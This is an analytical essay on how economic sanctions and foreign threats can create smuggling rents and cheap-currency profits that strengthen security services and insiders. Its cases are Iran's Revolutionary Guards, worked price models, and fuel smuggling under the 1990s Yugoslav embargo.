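# How sanctions and foreign threats can enrich and empower security services and regime insiders

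## What it means for coercion to benefit security services

Governments use economic sanctions, sabotage and military threats to change what another government does, or to remove some of its capabilities, without conquering it. But some people in the targeted state may gain from the pressure, such as an officer who controls a border crossing or a firm that can still import when its competitors can't. If those people are also the most opposed to concession, the pressure works against its purpose.

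Much of this argument concerns Iran. Alemzadeh (2024), in *IRGC and Terrorism-Related Sanctions*, describes several analysts' claim that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's ruling system, profits from sanctions, especially those that the 2015 nuclear agreement was meant to remove in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. They say businessmen with Guards connections take over work that foreign companies have abandoned, and Guards officers with contacts across the region sell oil that the national oil company cannot. Alemzadeh thinks this may be why many hard-liners, including senior Guards, opposed or even sabotaged efforts to revive the agreement after the United States left it in 2018. An officer can also oppose a deal out of conviction or distrust. But according to the Middle East Institute's *Real Iran splits and the myth of division*, much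 of the Iranian elite accepts that sanctions hurt and would welcome an agreement, and the disagreement is mostly over how much to concede and how to avoid appearing to surrender.

In *International Law, Security, and Sanctions*, a review of the research, Mallard and Sun (2024) cite accounts on which the embargo of the 1990s strengthened Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. They also cite work suggesting that very broad sanctions can reinforce a government and weaken civil society, for instance because protesters who lose access to banks can no longer raise money. In that case, rulers gain power over their opponents without anyone in the security services making money. The more familiar explanation is that sanctions create rents, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, for whoever keeps access to trade that others have lost.

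### Sanctions, sabotage and threats of attack

Sanctions are coercive measures that stop short of armed force. Comprehensive sanctions ban most trade with a country. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a guide from the US Treasury office that runs American sanctions, describes them as "broad jurisdiction-based" and gives Cuba and North Korea as examples. The UN Security Council imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and Haiti and the former Yugoslavia came under similar embargoes soon after.

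Targeted sanctions apply to named people, firms or sectors. When OFAC puts someone on its main list, it freezes any property they hold within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them. The same restrictions apply to any company in which listed persons together own at least half, even if the company itself is not listed. Mallard and Sun recount that embargoes in the 1990s caused a backlash by harming civilians, and that the Security Council moved towards targeted measures after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

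The line between comprehensive and targeted sanctions is blurry in practice. A sanction on shipping or insurance affects every kind of trade, and banks that fear American fines often refuse even business that the law still permits. A country can therefore lose most of its ordinary commerce under measures that lawyers would call targeted. Who benefits depends on who can still trade, and the legal label is a poor guide to that.

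Secondary sanctions penalise third parties for dealing with the target. *‘Secondary Sanctions’* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press legal volume, illustrates them with an American executive order of January 2020. Under that order, the Treasury can cut off or restrict a foreign bank's correspondent account in the United States, which the bank uses to make dollar payments, if it knowingly handles a significant transaction for certain sectors of the Iranian economy. This applies even if the bank, its client and the deal have no connection to the United States. Few international banks could survive without such an account. OFAC notes that explicit secondary sanctions were once confined to a few programmes, such as the one on Iran, but have become more common. They tend to drive out large, reputable intermediaries first, leaving the trade to people with little to lose in America.

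In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. A state using brute force takes or destroys what it wants. Coercion leaves the target a choice, so the target must expect the violence and be able to avoid it by giving way. In political science, a compellent threat is a demand to change the status quo, backed by a threat of military force. Todd Sechser's dataset *Militarized Compellent Threats* collects such demands between states from 1918 to 2001.

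Sabotage, the deliberate and usually covert wrecking of equipment or computer systems, can be either brute force or coercion. A single unexplained explosion is brute force, but a series of them is coercion if there is an understanding that they will stop when the target stops its programme. Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 were closer to brute force, since Israel's stated aim was to destroy the core of the enrichment programme. This section uses "coercion" to cover both because it asks who benefits inside the target country, and a government reorganises itself after a bombing whether or not the attacker made a demand.

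Sanctions and attacks may help insiders in different ways, though this is an expectation rather than a finding. Sanctions change prices and access, so they first affect who gets money. A threat of attack changes who wins arguments in the cabinet. An actual attack may also kill senior officials, and soldiers have a strong claim to posts that must be filled during an emergency. In most real cases, the two kinds of pressure occur together.

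### The Revolutionary Guards and other insiders

Security services are the armed and intelligence bodies that protect a government. Regime insiders are people and firms whose income depends on closeness to the rulers. The groups overlap, but a businessman who imports cars through a minister's favour is an insider outside the security services, while a conscript in a missile unit belongs to a security service and may be poor.

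The Revolutionary Guards are the most important example of the overlap. Iran's clerical leaders created them after the 1979 revolution as a counterweight to the regular army, which they distrusted. According to *The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC)*, a reference page from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, they have more than 190,000 troops, about half of them conscripts. They have their own ground, naval and air forces, a volunteer militia called the Basij, and the Quds Force, which arms and trains allied groups abroad. They also own a large business empire that began with reconstruction work after the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. They answer to the supreme leader, not to the elected president or parliament. Under Article 110 of the constitution, quoted in the Office of the Supreme Leader's *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the leader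 commands all the armed forces and appoints and dismisses the Guards' chief commander. Since March 2026 the leader has been Mojtaba Khamenei, whose father and predecessor, Ali Khamenei, died in a US-Israeli strike on February 28.

In practice, the relationship may be less one-sided than this formal chain of command suggests. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026), a strongly worded assessment from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, relays reports that senior Guards figures pressed the clerical assembly that chooses the leader to pick Mojtaba Khamenei, in some cases by threatening members and their families. If the reports are accurate, the new leader owes his office partly to men who are formally his subordinates.

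### Richer, relatively richer, or in charge

"Sanctions strengthened the Guards" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of the others. A service makes an absolute gain if it ends up richer than it would have been without the coercion. It makes a relative gain if it ends up with a larger share of what is left, even if it is poorer. It gains command over policy if it can make or block decisions that others used to make.

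An invented country has a national income of 100, of which the security service's companies earn 10. Without foreign pressure, these figures would stay the same. The table shows three ways that pressure might change them.

| | National income | Service's income | Service's share | Who decides on foreign talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 100 | 10 | 10% | Civilian cabinet |
| Relative gain only | 70 | 9 | 12.9% | Civilian cabinet |
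| Absolute gain only | 115 | 11 | 9.6% | Civilian cabinet |
| Command only | 70 | 6 | 8.6% | Service holds a veto |

The "absolute gain only" row shows a growing economy because a service that earns more while the economy shrinks must also gain share. Pressure can therefore raise a service's income without raising its share only if it sets off a boom, for instance when a threatened government borrows heavily to rearm and civilian suppliers do even better than the service's own firms. A service's share can, however, rise even while its income falls.

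Sanctions can enrich individual members of a security service without benefiting the organisation. Alemzadeh argues that money from smuggled oil is hard to bring back into Iran's open economy, so individual Guards can profit while the organisation's domestic companies, which need foreign partners and imported equipment, lose business. Iran's conduct in the nuclear talks also suggests that isolation hurt the Guards' businesses. Its negotiators first insisted that Washington take the Guards off its list of terrorist organisations, then dropped that demand and asked for terms that would let the Guards do civilian business at home. The Guards would have had little need for this concession if they had been benefiting greatly from isolation, although the request came from the Iranian state and may not reflect what every commander wanted.

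Company accounts don't show who controls policy, so the evidence has to come from episodes in which officials disagreed and one side prevailed. In one such episode in April 2026, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi announced after talks with the United States that the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, was completely open. An abrupt correction followed. According to *Who is actually calling the shots in Iran* (Krieg, 2026), the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, a former Guards commander, is understood to have complained to the Guards that Araghchi had exceeded his instructions. Euronews (2026) relayed reports, some of them second-hand, that neither Araghchi nor the speaker of parliament could take decisions without the Guards' approval.

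The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) instead describes a collective leadership in which the Guards are one member alongside the regular military and the heads of the three branches of government. By December, Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, saw Mojtaba Khamenei consolidating his own power, partly through Mohsen Rezaei, a wartime Guards commander whom he had chosen in August to run the security council. A former commander in a powerful post may serve the Guards' interests or the leader's, and we can't tell which from his biography alone.

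### The problem of proof

Governments often come under sanctions after repressing protests, arming militias abroad or pursuing weapons programmes, all of which require a capable security service. A service that is strong under sanctions may therefore have been strong before them, and may even be the reason for them. The European Union listed the Guards as a terrorist organisation after their part in the killing of protesters in January 2026. A comparison of countries with and without such a listing would show more powerful security forces in the listed countries, but it would not show what effect the listing had.

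The Guards' growth shows how hard it is to assign causes. They moved into construction in the years after the war with Iraq, well before the nuclear sanctions that are usually credited or blamed for their growth. Their political influence is also long-standing. In *Political Succession in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Alfoneh (2019) predicted that the next supreme leader, whoever he was, would be beholden to the Guards. He wrote this in February 2019, seven years before the strike that killed Ali Khamenei, so the strike cannot fully explain their influence over his successor. It may still have accelerated their rise or changed which officers gained the most power. The forecast doesn't rule out sanctions as a cause either, since Iran had by then lived under American sanctions of one kind or another for most of four decades.

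The effects of sanctions can also be difficult to separate from those of other events. Alemzadeh notes some evidence that the Guards' influence in Iraq, Syria and Yemen dipped for a few years, but finds it hard to say whether the cause was sanctions or the American killing of the Quds Force commander Qassem Soleimani in 2020. Mallard and Sun caution that verdicts on whether sanctions work often depend on the evaluator's method and political leanings.

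Better evidence would compare changes in the Guards' share of contracts with the timing of sanctions. Sanctions on Iran tightened around 2010, eased after the 2015 agreement, and tightened again when the United States left it in May 2018. If the Guards' share rose, fell and rose again on roughly those dates, sanctions would be a plausible cause. A steady rise from the early 1990s would suggest another cause. However, a share that did not fall during the years of relief would not prove that sanctions had no part in raising it, because an organisation that has won a port or a telephone company rarely gives it back.

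Comparing companies that have security connections with similar companies that don't gives better evidence. Suppose that after sanctions, revenue falls by 5 per cent at the connected companies and by 30 per cent at the others. The 25-point gap excludes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a fall in the oil price, so it is decent evidence of relative gain. It is not evidence of absolute gain, since the connected companies still lost money. The gap can also exaggerate their advantage if they took contracts from the other companies, because each transferred contract counts twice, once as a gain for the connected group and once as a loss for the comparison group.

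Measuring absolute gain requires a comparison with what would have happened without sanctions. The nearest substitute is a country that has a similar economy and a similarly entrenched security service but is not under sanctions. Such countries are scarce. Around 30 countries are under sanctions of some sort, by Mallard and Sun's count, and those most like Iran are quite likely to be among them. People make claims about absolute gain most freely, but these claims usually rest on weaker evidence than claims about relative gain.

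### Four levels of military control over a technical programme

When a threat is directed at a weapons laboratory or a reactor rather than an economy, "the military took over" is as ambiguous as "the Guards got stronger". There are four levels of control to distinguish.

1. Guarding sites. Soldiers protect the buildings and perhaps the airspace above them. Civilians still decide what happens inside.
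2. Vetting staff and information. Security officers decide who may work on the programme, who may travel and what the staff may publish.
3. Directing the work. Military officials set the goals and the schedule, even if a civilian agency or a private company still employs the scientists.
4. Owning the programme. The armed forces hold the budget and the facilities, employ the staff and keep what they produce.

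A programme can stay at one level for decades or skip levels. The largest change in authority comes between vetting and directing, because soldiers then begin to choose what gets built. This change can also be the hardest to see from outside. A guard post or a transfer of ownership is usually visible, but an officer who can exclude any scientist from a project has a good deal of influence over its direction without ever issuing a technical order.

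Iran's ballistic missiles belong at the top of the scale. Gambrell reports in *What to know about Iran's Revolutionary Guard* that the Guards oversee the arsenal, and their air force runs the missile programme. Funding is a less reliable sign of control. According to CFR, the Guards' business income helps fund the nuclear programme, among other things, but civilians can direct work that a service pays for, and a service can be in charge of a programme even if the money comes from the ordinary state budget.

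## How trade restrictions create profits for those who can evade them

An embargo makes money for some people by raising the domestic price of a good above its price abroad. When legal importers stop bringing a product in, less of it reaches the market and buyers bid up the price. Anyone who can still get it across the border buys at the foreign price and sells at the higher domestic one. After covering the costs of evasion, such as bribes, false papers and seized cargo, they keep the rest of the difference as economic rent.

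In a hypothetical market, demand is P = 200 − Q, where Q is the number of units on sale and P is the price at which buyers will take them all. The world price is 100 and importers compete freely, so the price at home is also 100 and 100 units sell. Then foreign governments impose an embargo, and only 60 units get through. Buyers will pay 200 − 60 = 140 for each unit, which leaves a margin of 40 over the world price.

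A margin of 40 a unit is enough for a carrier protected by the security service, which spends only 15 a unit on evasion because the border guards wave its trucks through. It keeps 25 a unit, or 1,500 on all 60 units. An unprotected carrier would spend 45 a unit, mostly on bribes and lost cargo, and lose 5 on each unit, so it stays out of the trade.

The service can profit from this without owning any trucks. It could charge the carrier 20 a unit for protection, and the carrier would still find the trade worthwhile. The 1,500 may therefore go to a company, to the service's budget or to an officer personally, and the market price would be the same in each case.

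Buyers lose 3,200. They pay an extra 40 on each of the 60 units they still buy, or 2,400 in total. The protected carrier keeps 1,500 of this and spends 900 on evasion, though some of that 900 will be bribes and so income for the people who take them. The other 800, which nobody receives, is the value above the old price that buyers would have got from the 40 units they no longer buy. Some would have paid almost 140 for a unit and others barely more than 100, so the loss averages 20 per unit.

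Domestic producers can earn this kind of rent as well as smugglers. A factory that makes the same good for 120 a unit could not compete at a price of 100, but it earns 20 a unit at 140. In *Political Economy of International Sanctions*, a survey of the research, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2024) point out that a government in control of such a sheltered industry could gain wealth from sanctions, and popularity too if citizens rally to it. Restrictions on exports push the domestic price below the foreign price, because goods that producers can't sell abroad pile up at home. Whoever can buy those goods at home and get them out of the country earns the difference.

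### How insiders can lose money and gain share

Suppose that before the embargo the insiders earned 2,000 from legal business and everyone else earned 8,000. The embargo eliminates the insiders' legal profit, leaving them with the 1,500 from smuggling. Everyone else bears the buyers' loss of 3,200, which we treat for simplicity as lost income, and ends with 4,800. Total income has fallen from 10,000 to 6,300. The insiders have lost 25 per cent of their income and everyone else has lost 40 per cent, so the insiders' share of the total has risen from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent.

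The result depends on how much legal business the insiders had to lose. If the embargo had destroyed less than 1,500 of their legal profit, they would have been richer in absolute terms. If it destroyed all 2,000, they would still gain share as long as smuggling brought in more than 1,200. If smuggling brought in between 1,200 and 2,000, they would be poorer than before but have a larger share at home.

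Insiders in that position could disagree about a deal to lift the embargo, even if their finances were the same. They would have a financial reason to support it if they expected to recover their old business, but they might prefer to keep the embargo if they expected foreign companies to take that business, or if they cared more about staying ahead of domestic rivals than about money.

### What removes the rent

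The protected carrier's profit depends on evading the embargo more cheaply than others can. If anyone could evade it for 15 a unit, new carriers would enter until the price fell to 115. At that price, 85 units would sell and no carrier would earn a rent.

Enforcement can also remove the protected carrier's profit. Suppose patrols and bank checks raise its costs to 45 a unit, the same as everyone else's. It would lose money at a price of 140, so deliveries fall to 55 units, the price rises to 145, and all the carriers just cover their costs. To stop the trade altogether, enforcement has to cost smugglers more than 100 a unit, because the keenest buyer will pay almost 200 for a good that costs 100 abroad.

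| Cost of evasion per unit | Units sold | Price | Protected carrier's profit | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 for the protected carrier, 45 for others | 60 | 140 | 1,500 | 3,200 |
| 15 for everyone | 85 | 115 | 0 | 1,388 |
| 45 for everyone | 55 | 145 | 0 | 3,488 |
| More than 100 for everyone | 0 | – | 0 | 5,000 |

Both remedies have a drawback for the governments that impose the embargo. Open evasion removes the insiders' rent but also most of the economic pressure, while strict enforcement maintains the pressure but raises prices for ordinary buyers.

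Half-hearted enforcement may even help the insiders. If patrols reduce deliveries to 55 units but leave the protected carrier's costs at 15, the carrier earns 30 on each unit, or 1,650 in all, more than it made before the crackdown. It could earn the same amount by holding back five units itself. It would not want to hold back many more, because the unprotected carriers would find the trade worth entering at any price above 145.

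Profit margins on evading trade restrictions should also shrink over time as more traders learn the routes. Gutmann and colleagues observe that much of the cost of sanctions comes from adjusting to them, and that this cost falls as a country finds new suppliers and investors. If margins stay wide for years, the most likely reasons are that enforcement keeps getting tougher or that somebody is keeping competitors out.

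### Who captures the rent

William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg built the standard account of how sanctions affect politics inside the target country. It belongs to public choice, the branch of economics that explains political decisions by the interests of the people who make and influence them. *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg 1988) treats the policy that foreigners object to as the outcome of a contest between domestic groups. The policy's supporters will press for less of it if it becomes more expensive or if their incomes fall. But sanctions may also impoverish its opponents, leaving them less money to fight it, and the policy may end up stronger.

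The total damage sanctions do is therefore a poor guide to their political effect. In a later survey, *The Political Economy of Economic Sanctions*, Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2007) conclude that sanctions will normally lead a regime to change course only if they affect its supporters and opponents differently. They had earlier given the example of apartheid South Africa, where white people spent three times as large a share of their income on cigarettes as black people did. A ban on selling tobacco to the country would have cost white people proportionally more.

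Supporters of the regime may recover through smuggling what they lose in legal trade. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2000), in *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions*, list the target country's leaders among those best placed to capture the profits. They also argue that sanctions by many countries are more likely than sanctions by one to enrich people inside the target. When the United States alone restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, farmers in Canada, Australia and Argentina could legally sell in its place, and they earned much of the profit. If nearly every country refused to sell computers to Iraq, only illegal sales would remain, and Iraqi merchants would probably handle many of them.

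Some skeptics of multilateral sanctions cite an analysis of 115 sanctions episodes since 1914 that found no significant relationship between international cooperation and success. This is weak evidence for the rent mechanism in particular. Governments may seek allies mainly in the hardest cases, which would hide any benefit of cooperation.

### Turning rent into loyalty

Kaempfer and Lowenberg later worked with William Mertens on what a dictator does with the money. Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens (2004), in *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator*, adapt a model by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, in which a ruler produces power from two inputs, loyalty and repression. An earlier paper by Mertens (2000), in *Economic Sanctions in a Dictatorship Model*, sets out the steps. The ruler chooses the mix of loyalty (L) and repression (R) that gives the desired amount of power at the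 lowest cost:

minimise P_L · L + P_R · R

P_L and P_R are the prices of loyalty and repression. To repress, a ruler spends money on police, courts and prisons. To secure loyalty, the ruler grants favours, such as contracts and licences, which work because the ruler can withdraw them. Permission to smuggle fits this description well. A carrier that earns 25 a unit under protection, and would lose 5 without it, has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever commands the border.

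Sanctions change both the ruler's budget and these two prices. For repression, Mertens breaks the change into three parts, where s is the severity of sanctions, E the performance of the economy and q the strength of the opposition:

dP_R/ds = (∂P_R/∂E)(∂E/∂s) + (∂P_R/∂q)(∂q/∂s) + ∂P_R/∂s

The first part is negative because sanctions damage the economy, and a poorer population has fewer resources for resistance and is cheaper to police. The second is positive if sanctions strengthen the opposition and zero otherwise. The third is positive if the sanctions cover things the police need, such as vehicles or surveillance equipment.

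Hardship turns some citizens against the ruler, while others rally to a government under foreign pressure. Mertens expects the loyalty of powerful groups close to the ruler to become easier to secure, because they want a share of the smuggling profits. A ruler could thus lose public support while the officer corps becomes more loyal.

A dictator could create the same scarcity by restricting imports himself. Mertens argues that the dictator would prefer a foreign embargo because foreign governments then bear much of the cost of enforcement, and he can blame them for the shortages.

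The weak point in Mertens's argument is the assumption that a ruler gains more from sanctions rents than he loses in taxes. Mertens reasons that most autocracies depend little on income tax, but many of them depend on customs duties and state oil sales, which an embargo directly reduces. In the invented market, a duty of 20 a unit on legal imports would have raised the price to 120 and brought in 1,600 on 80 units, more than the 1,500 that smuggling yields. The model therefore explains what a ruler would do with extra money from sanctions, but does not establish that he gets any.

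Duties go to the treasury, while smuggling profits go first to whoever controls the route. If the security service controls it, an embargo could leave the ruler with less to spend and the service with more. He might then depend on the service more than it depends on him. A model with a single dictator and a single budget can't represent this shift.

*Dealing with Tyranny*, a study of sanctions and the survival of authoritarian rulers, supports the doubt about revenue. It argues that sanctions destabilise monarchies and personalist regimes, those built around one leader, more readily than other autocracies. These rulers pay for patronage partly with foreign aid and taxes on trade, so they are more vulnerable when that income stops.

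How centralised a regime is may affect who profits from evading trade restrictions. In *Breaking Bad*, Lynch (2025) expects a narrow leadership such as North Korea's to control illicit trade and keep most of the proceeds, while in Russia a wider network of businessmen and officials competes for them. Lynch's statistical analysis of 205 countries and territories from 2000 to 2018 links sanctions to flows of money into offshore financial centres. It doesn't show who ends up with the money, since these flows could include both a dictator's smuggling profits and the savings of a worried factory owner.

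Rulers can also gain relative to their opponents without earning any rent. In the model in *Targeting Autocrats* (Oechslin 2013), autocrats under sanctions cut public goods to make the private sector less productive, which leaves potential challengers with fewer resources. When roads and power stations decay under sanctions, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the government is short of money or is neglecting them to weaken its opponents.

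### When the opposition gets the rent

Smuggling profits go to whoever can use a route, and governments don't control every route. Mertens compares two opposition groups of equal size, one in the capital and the other in a border town. The border group can bring goods across and may fund itself from the profit, while the group in the capital gets poorer along with everyone else. If the opposition's gains are large enough, repression and loyalty both become more expensive for the ruler, who ends up with less power than before the sanctions.

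A movement can have popular support but no access to the ports where smuggled goods arrive. In Haiti, Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency with 67 per cent of the vote before soldiers overthrew him in 1991, but his supporters controlled none of the borders or harbours. According to Mertens, the military government took the smuggling profits inside Haiti, and repression increased. Firms across the border in the Dominican Republic also did very well, since they were among the few sellers left under the trade restrictions and their government had little interest in stopping them.

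In 1993 the United Nations added an oil and arms embargo, and enforcement improved. Mertens interprets this as the case in which sanctions are severe enough to reduce everyone's rents, including the rulers'. The officers signed an agreement to let Aristide return within four months. The UN then lifted the sanctions, prematurely in Mertens's view, and the officers broke the agreement. They gave up power only in 1994, when an American invasion force was on its way. Haiti is decent evidence that tighter enforcement can bring a profiteering government to negotiate, but it gives little support to the idea that enforcement can remove one.

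An opposition can also benefit from sanctions without smuggling anything. Kaempfer and Lowenberg describe a signalling effect: sanctions show people that foreigners also reject their government's policy, which makes joining the opposition seem less hopeless, so more people join. This effect depends more on publicity than on economic damage, so a sports boycott might produce it while creating little profit for smugglers.

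### Cheap dollars as a second rent

Insiders can profit from a price gap without smuggling anything. When sanctions cut a country's export earnings, foreign currency becomes scarce and its market price rises. The government may respond by selling some of its dollars below the market price to importers of food or medicine. Whoever receives those dollars pays less than they are worth. Access to this profit depends on an official's approval rather than a border guard's cooperation, and the state bears the cost in lost revenue.

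Iran has had multiple exchange rates on and off for decades. By the end of the war with Iraq in 1988, it had 12 official rates for the dollar, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). It moved to a single rate in 2002, but this system broke down in 2012 under American and European sanctions. In 2013 the gap between the official and market rates was up to 300 per cent, according to Al-Monitor (2015), a news site covering the Middle East. Sanctions can therefore bring multiple rates back, but Iran's government had used them long before the nuclear dispute.

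On April 10, 2018, as the rial plunged, Iran's government fixed the dollar at 42,000 rials. Central Banking's *Iran seeks to unify exchange rates amid rial plunge* describes this rate as open to everyone and meant to close the gap with the market rate. The gap reopened as the rial kept falling. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that by July 2020 the central bank was selling dollars at 42,000 rials only to importers of necessities. Exporters had to sell their foreign currency through the NIMA system, where the rate was 184,450 rials. Licensed currency exchangers recorded their trades at 228,149.

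At those rates, an importer with permission to buy $1 million at the official price paid 42 billion rials for dollars worth about 228 billion, a difference worth roughly $816,000. The importer could have kept nearly all of that by selling the goods at market prices, or by inflating the invoice and diverting the spare dollars, but would have kept none of it if the whole subsidy was passed on to customers.

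Exporters who sold their dollars through NIMA received about 19 per cent less than they would have at the exchangers' rate. An exporter with enough protection to keep its dollars out of the official system avoided that loss, and so had an advantage over law-abiding competitors even if both sold the same goods abroad at the same price.

The Iranian business newspaper Financial Tribune argues that when a country has several exchange rates, profit depends more on access to cheap currency than on efficiency, so badly run firms with good connections outlast better-run firms without them. Those connections can be to people outside the security services. *Recurrent exchange rate shocks and anfal in Iran*, a scholarly article, attributes one of the scandals that followed the 2018 policy to President Hassan Rouhani's brother.

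The next president, Ebrahim Raisi, scrapped the 42,000 rate. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster, reports that officials cited importers' rent-seeking and the waste of foreign currency. But the government kept a subsidised rate at a new level, and the gap between it and the market rate grew again. Financial Tribune's *Fixed-Rate Subsidized Forex Weighs on Iran’s Economy* put the market rate at about 1,090,000 rials, nearly 800,000 above the subsidised one. A buyer at the subsidised rate paid a little over a quarter of the market price for dollars. Ending such a subsidy removes the rent, but it also raises the price of bread and medicine, which helps explain why governments keep returning to it.

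Iran abolished NIMA in January 2025 and moved its trades to a new platform with more market-based, though still heavily managed, prices. *From Removing Preferential Currency Rates to Raising Gasoline Prices* (Aslani, 2026), an article on the opposition site Iran News Update, treats the preferential rates as having ended by September 2026. A month earlier, however, the gap between exchange rates was still widening. The dollar reached 2 million rials on the open market on August 23, 2026, and the central bank's governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, called the widening temporary, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran Merkez Bankası Başkanı, temel ürünler ve ilaç için döviz tedarikinde sorun*. *Iran's Dollar Surge to 270,000 Tomans Deepens Workers' Purchasing-Power Crisis* (Amiri, 2026), also on Iran News Update, puts the market price at 2.7 million rials by October 9.

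How much insiders make depends on the gap between the market exchange rate and the lower rate on the same day, and on how many dollars are sold at the lower rate, so a falling rial doesn't by itself show their profit. Hemmati said in August that the central bank had supplied an average of $175 million a day since the Iranian year began in March. If it sold all of that at 10 per cent below the market price, the buyers would together gain $17.5 million a day.

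## Smuggling networks under embargo in Yugoslavia and Iraq

In Serbia and Montenegro, the two republics left in Yugoslavia by 1992, customs officers, secret policemen, gangsters and fishermen each controlled part of the smuggling under the embargo. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government controlled most of the smuggling itself.

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia in 1991. On May 30, 1992, soon after war broke out in Bosnia, it banned trade with Serbia and Montenegro, along with scientific, cultural and sporting exchanges (Babic and Jokic, *The Ethics of International Sanctions*). In the standard account of what followed, *Criminalizing Consequences of Sanctions*, the political scientist Peter Andreas (2005) sorts the effects by place, inside the target country and in its neighbours, and by time, during the sanctions and after them. He argues that sanctions can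 make political leaders, organised criminals and foreign smugglers depend on one another. A government under embargo needs goods that it can't buy legally, and smugglers need protection from the police. Ordinary people who rely on smuggled petrol also come to accept the trade as normal.

### Fuel from Albania

Much of Yugoslavia's fuel came through Albania. *The Decade Horribilis* (Strazzari, 2007) cites estimates that in 1993 and 1994 about 200 boats a day crossed Lake Shkodër to Montenegro, and that oil smuggling there brought in roughly $1 million a day. Smugglers took nearly 500,000 litres a day across the nearby river Buna with the help of local police and customs officers. *Trade Over Sights* (Nikolic, Vucinic and colleagues, 1994), a report for the Belgrade weekly Vreme, describes boats with purpose-built tanks, cars with false-bottomed tanks, and pipelines across the river. Some of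 the fuel went on to Serbia and to the Bosnian Serbs.

A litre of petrol cost 1.15 to 1.35 German marks in Albania. Wholesale buyers on the Yugoslav side of the border paid 1.50 to 1.60, and drivers in the Kosovo town of Prizren paid at least 2.5. Using the midpoint of each range, the carriers who brought the fuel over the border grossed about 0.30 marks a litre, while the dealers who resold it grossed at least 0.95. A typical Albanian carrier earned 600 to 700 marks a month. The dealers also had costs and bribes to pay, but most of the margin was clearly available to people who did not have to go near the border.

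Officials also made the trade harder for some smugglers than for others. After Mihalj Kertes, an ally of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, took over the customs service, officers began fining Albanians 100 marks for carrying more petrol than a car's tank could hold. Albanian drivers also had to bribe customs officers and police patrols, and they complained that Yugoslav citizens paid no fine. Montenegro's government ordered private traders to sell their petrol to buying stations run by one company, Jugopetrol. Unequal costs like these preserve a smuggler's rent. But officials didn't always favour their own citizens. An exit tax on Yugoslavs had already shifted much of the small-scale traffic at one crossing to Albanians.

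Albania's leaders knew about the trade. The opposition press accused President Sali Berisha of agreeing to it with Montenegro's president in September 1993. Berisha acknowledged in 2006 that Albania had sent the fuel, and said he had always disagreed with the embargo because it harmed Kosovo and Montenegro (Tirana Times, *Albania broke UN Embargo to Yugoslavia*, 2006). Under Western pressure, the Albanian authorities arrested 30 people in one day in May 1994, and also some army officers. But a reporter for The Independent saw cars still passing Albanian police and customs posts, almost always without inspection (*Jerrycan petrol smugglers defy UN sanctions against Serbs*).

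Albania's total earnings are unclear. The estimate of $1 million a day is probably closer to turnover than to profit, because smugglers first had to buy the fuel, some of it from Greece. Such gains are also not typical, since sanctions on average reduce trade for the target's neighbours.

### Customs, state security and their partners

Small smugglers bribed whichever officer they met, but large shipments needed an arrangement with senior officials. Analysts in Belgrade told The Independent that most large-scale smuggling was a joint venture between the state and organised crime. A diplomat described official participation "from the top down".

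The customs service also moved cash. The Japan Times' *The Cyprus connection* (2002) summarises the findings of Morten Torkildsen, a financial investigator for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. Yugoslav officials took cash to Cyprus, and Kertes said he had once travelled with it and deposited it in the bank. Front companies there helped Yugoslavia evade the arms embargo. The registered owner of one told investigators she knew nothing about it.

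After his arrest in 2001, Milošević defended the secrecy by saying that the money had paid for arms and supplies for Serb forces in Bosnia and Croatia. He was accused of theft and had a motive to say this, but if it was even partly true, some of the proceeds went to armed forces rather than private individuals. The arrangement also made the customs chief, Kertes, unusually powerful. In Time's *Ratting Out Slobo*, a former paramilitary trainer calls him "the second most important man in the country".

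Serbia's State Security Service had worked with criminals long before the embargo. Strazzari dates the practice to the late 1960s, when the Yugoslav services began recruiting criminals for their covert war against émigrés and rewarding the recruits with favours. During the wars of the 1990s, criminals fought in paramilitary units and kept what they looted. According to an article in Vreme, the partnership between the state and the mafia was most obvious in oil. The magazine also mentioned talk of drug and arms deals, but said there was no evidence of them.

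The best-known beneficiary of the embargo on Yugoslavia was Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, who had robbed banks in Sweden in the 1970s and later led a paramilitary force in Croatia and Bosnia. He sold petrol and fertiliser. *Arkan's Smuggling Empire*, by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, puts his wealth at several dozen million marks when gunmen killed him in January 2000, and attributes it to support from the state, importers, bankers and the police. His case is good evidence that a regime insider could grow rich under sanctions, but it is less clear how much his protectors took, or whether they passed any of it to the service that employed them.

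### What outlasted the embargo

The UN suspended its trade sanctions in late 1995, after the Dayton agreement ended the war in Bosnia. The smugglers could stay in business because high cigarette taxes in western Europe created another price gap. According to IWPR, Arkan and a partner in Sweden belonged to a Europe-wide cigarette-smuggling network from 1997. That year, the number of cigarettes smuggled into Sweden more than doubled, to nearly 40 million.

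Ties between the security services and drug dealers came to light after Milošević fell from power in October 2000. AIM Press' *Police Stories* reports on a secret police hoard of more than 600 kilograms of heroin, and quotes an anonymous detective who said that large dealers ate and drank with police officials and were untouchable. IWPR's *Serbian Security Service Used Assassins, Engaged in Drug Trafficking* reports similar testimony from a former casino manager at Milošević's trial. These accounts support the idea of a lasting alliance, but they are weak evidence about the effect of sanctions, because heroin is illegal with or without an embargo and the trade route from Turkey through Yugoslavia was decades old.

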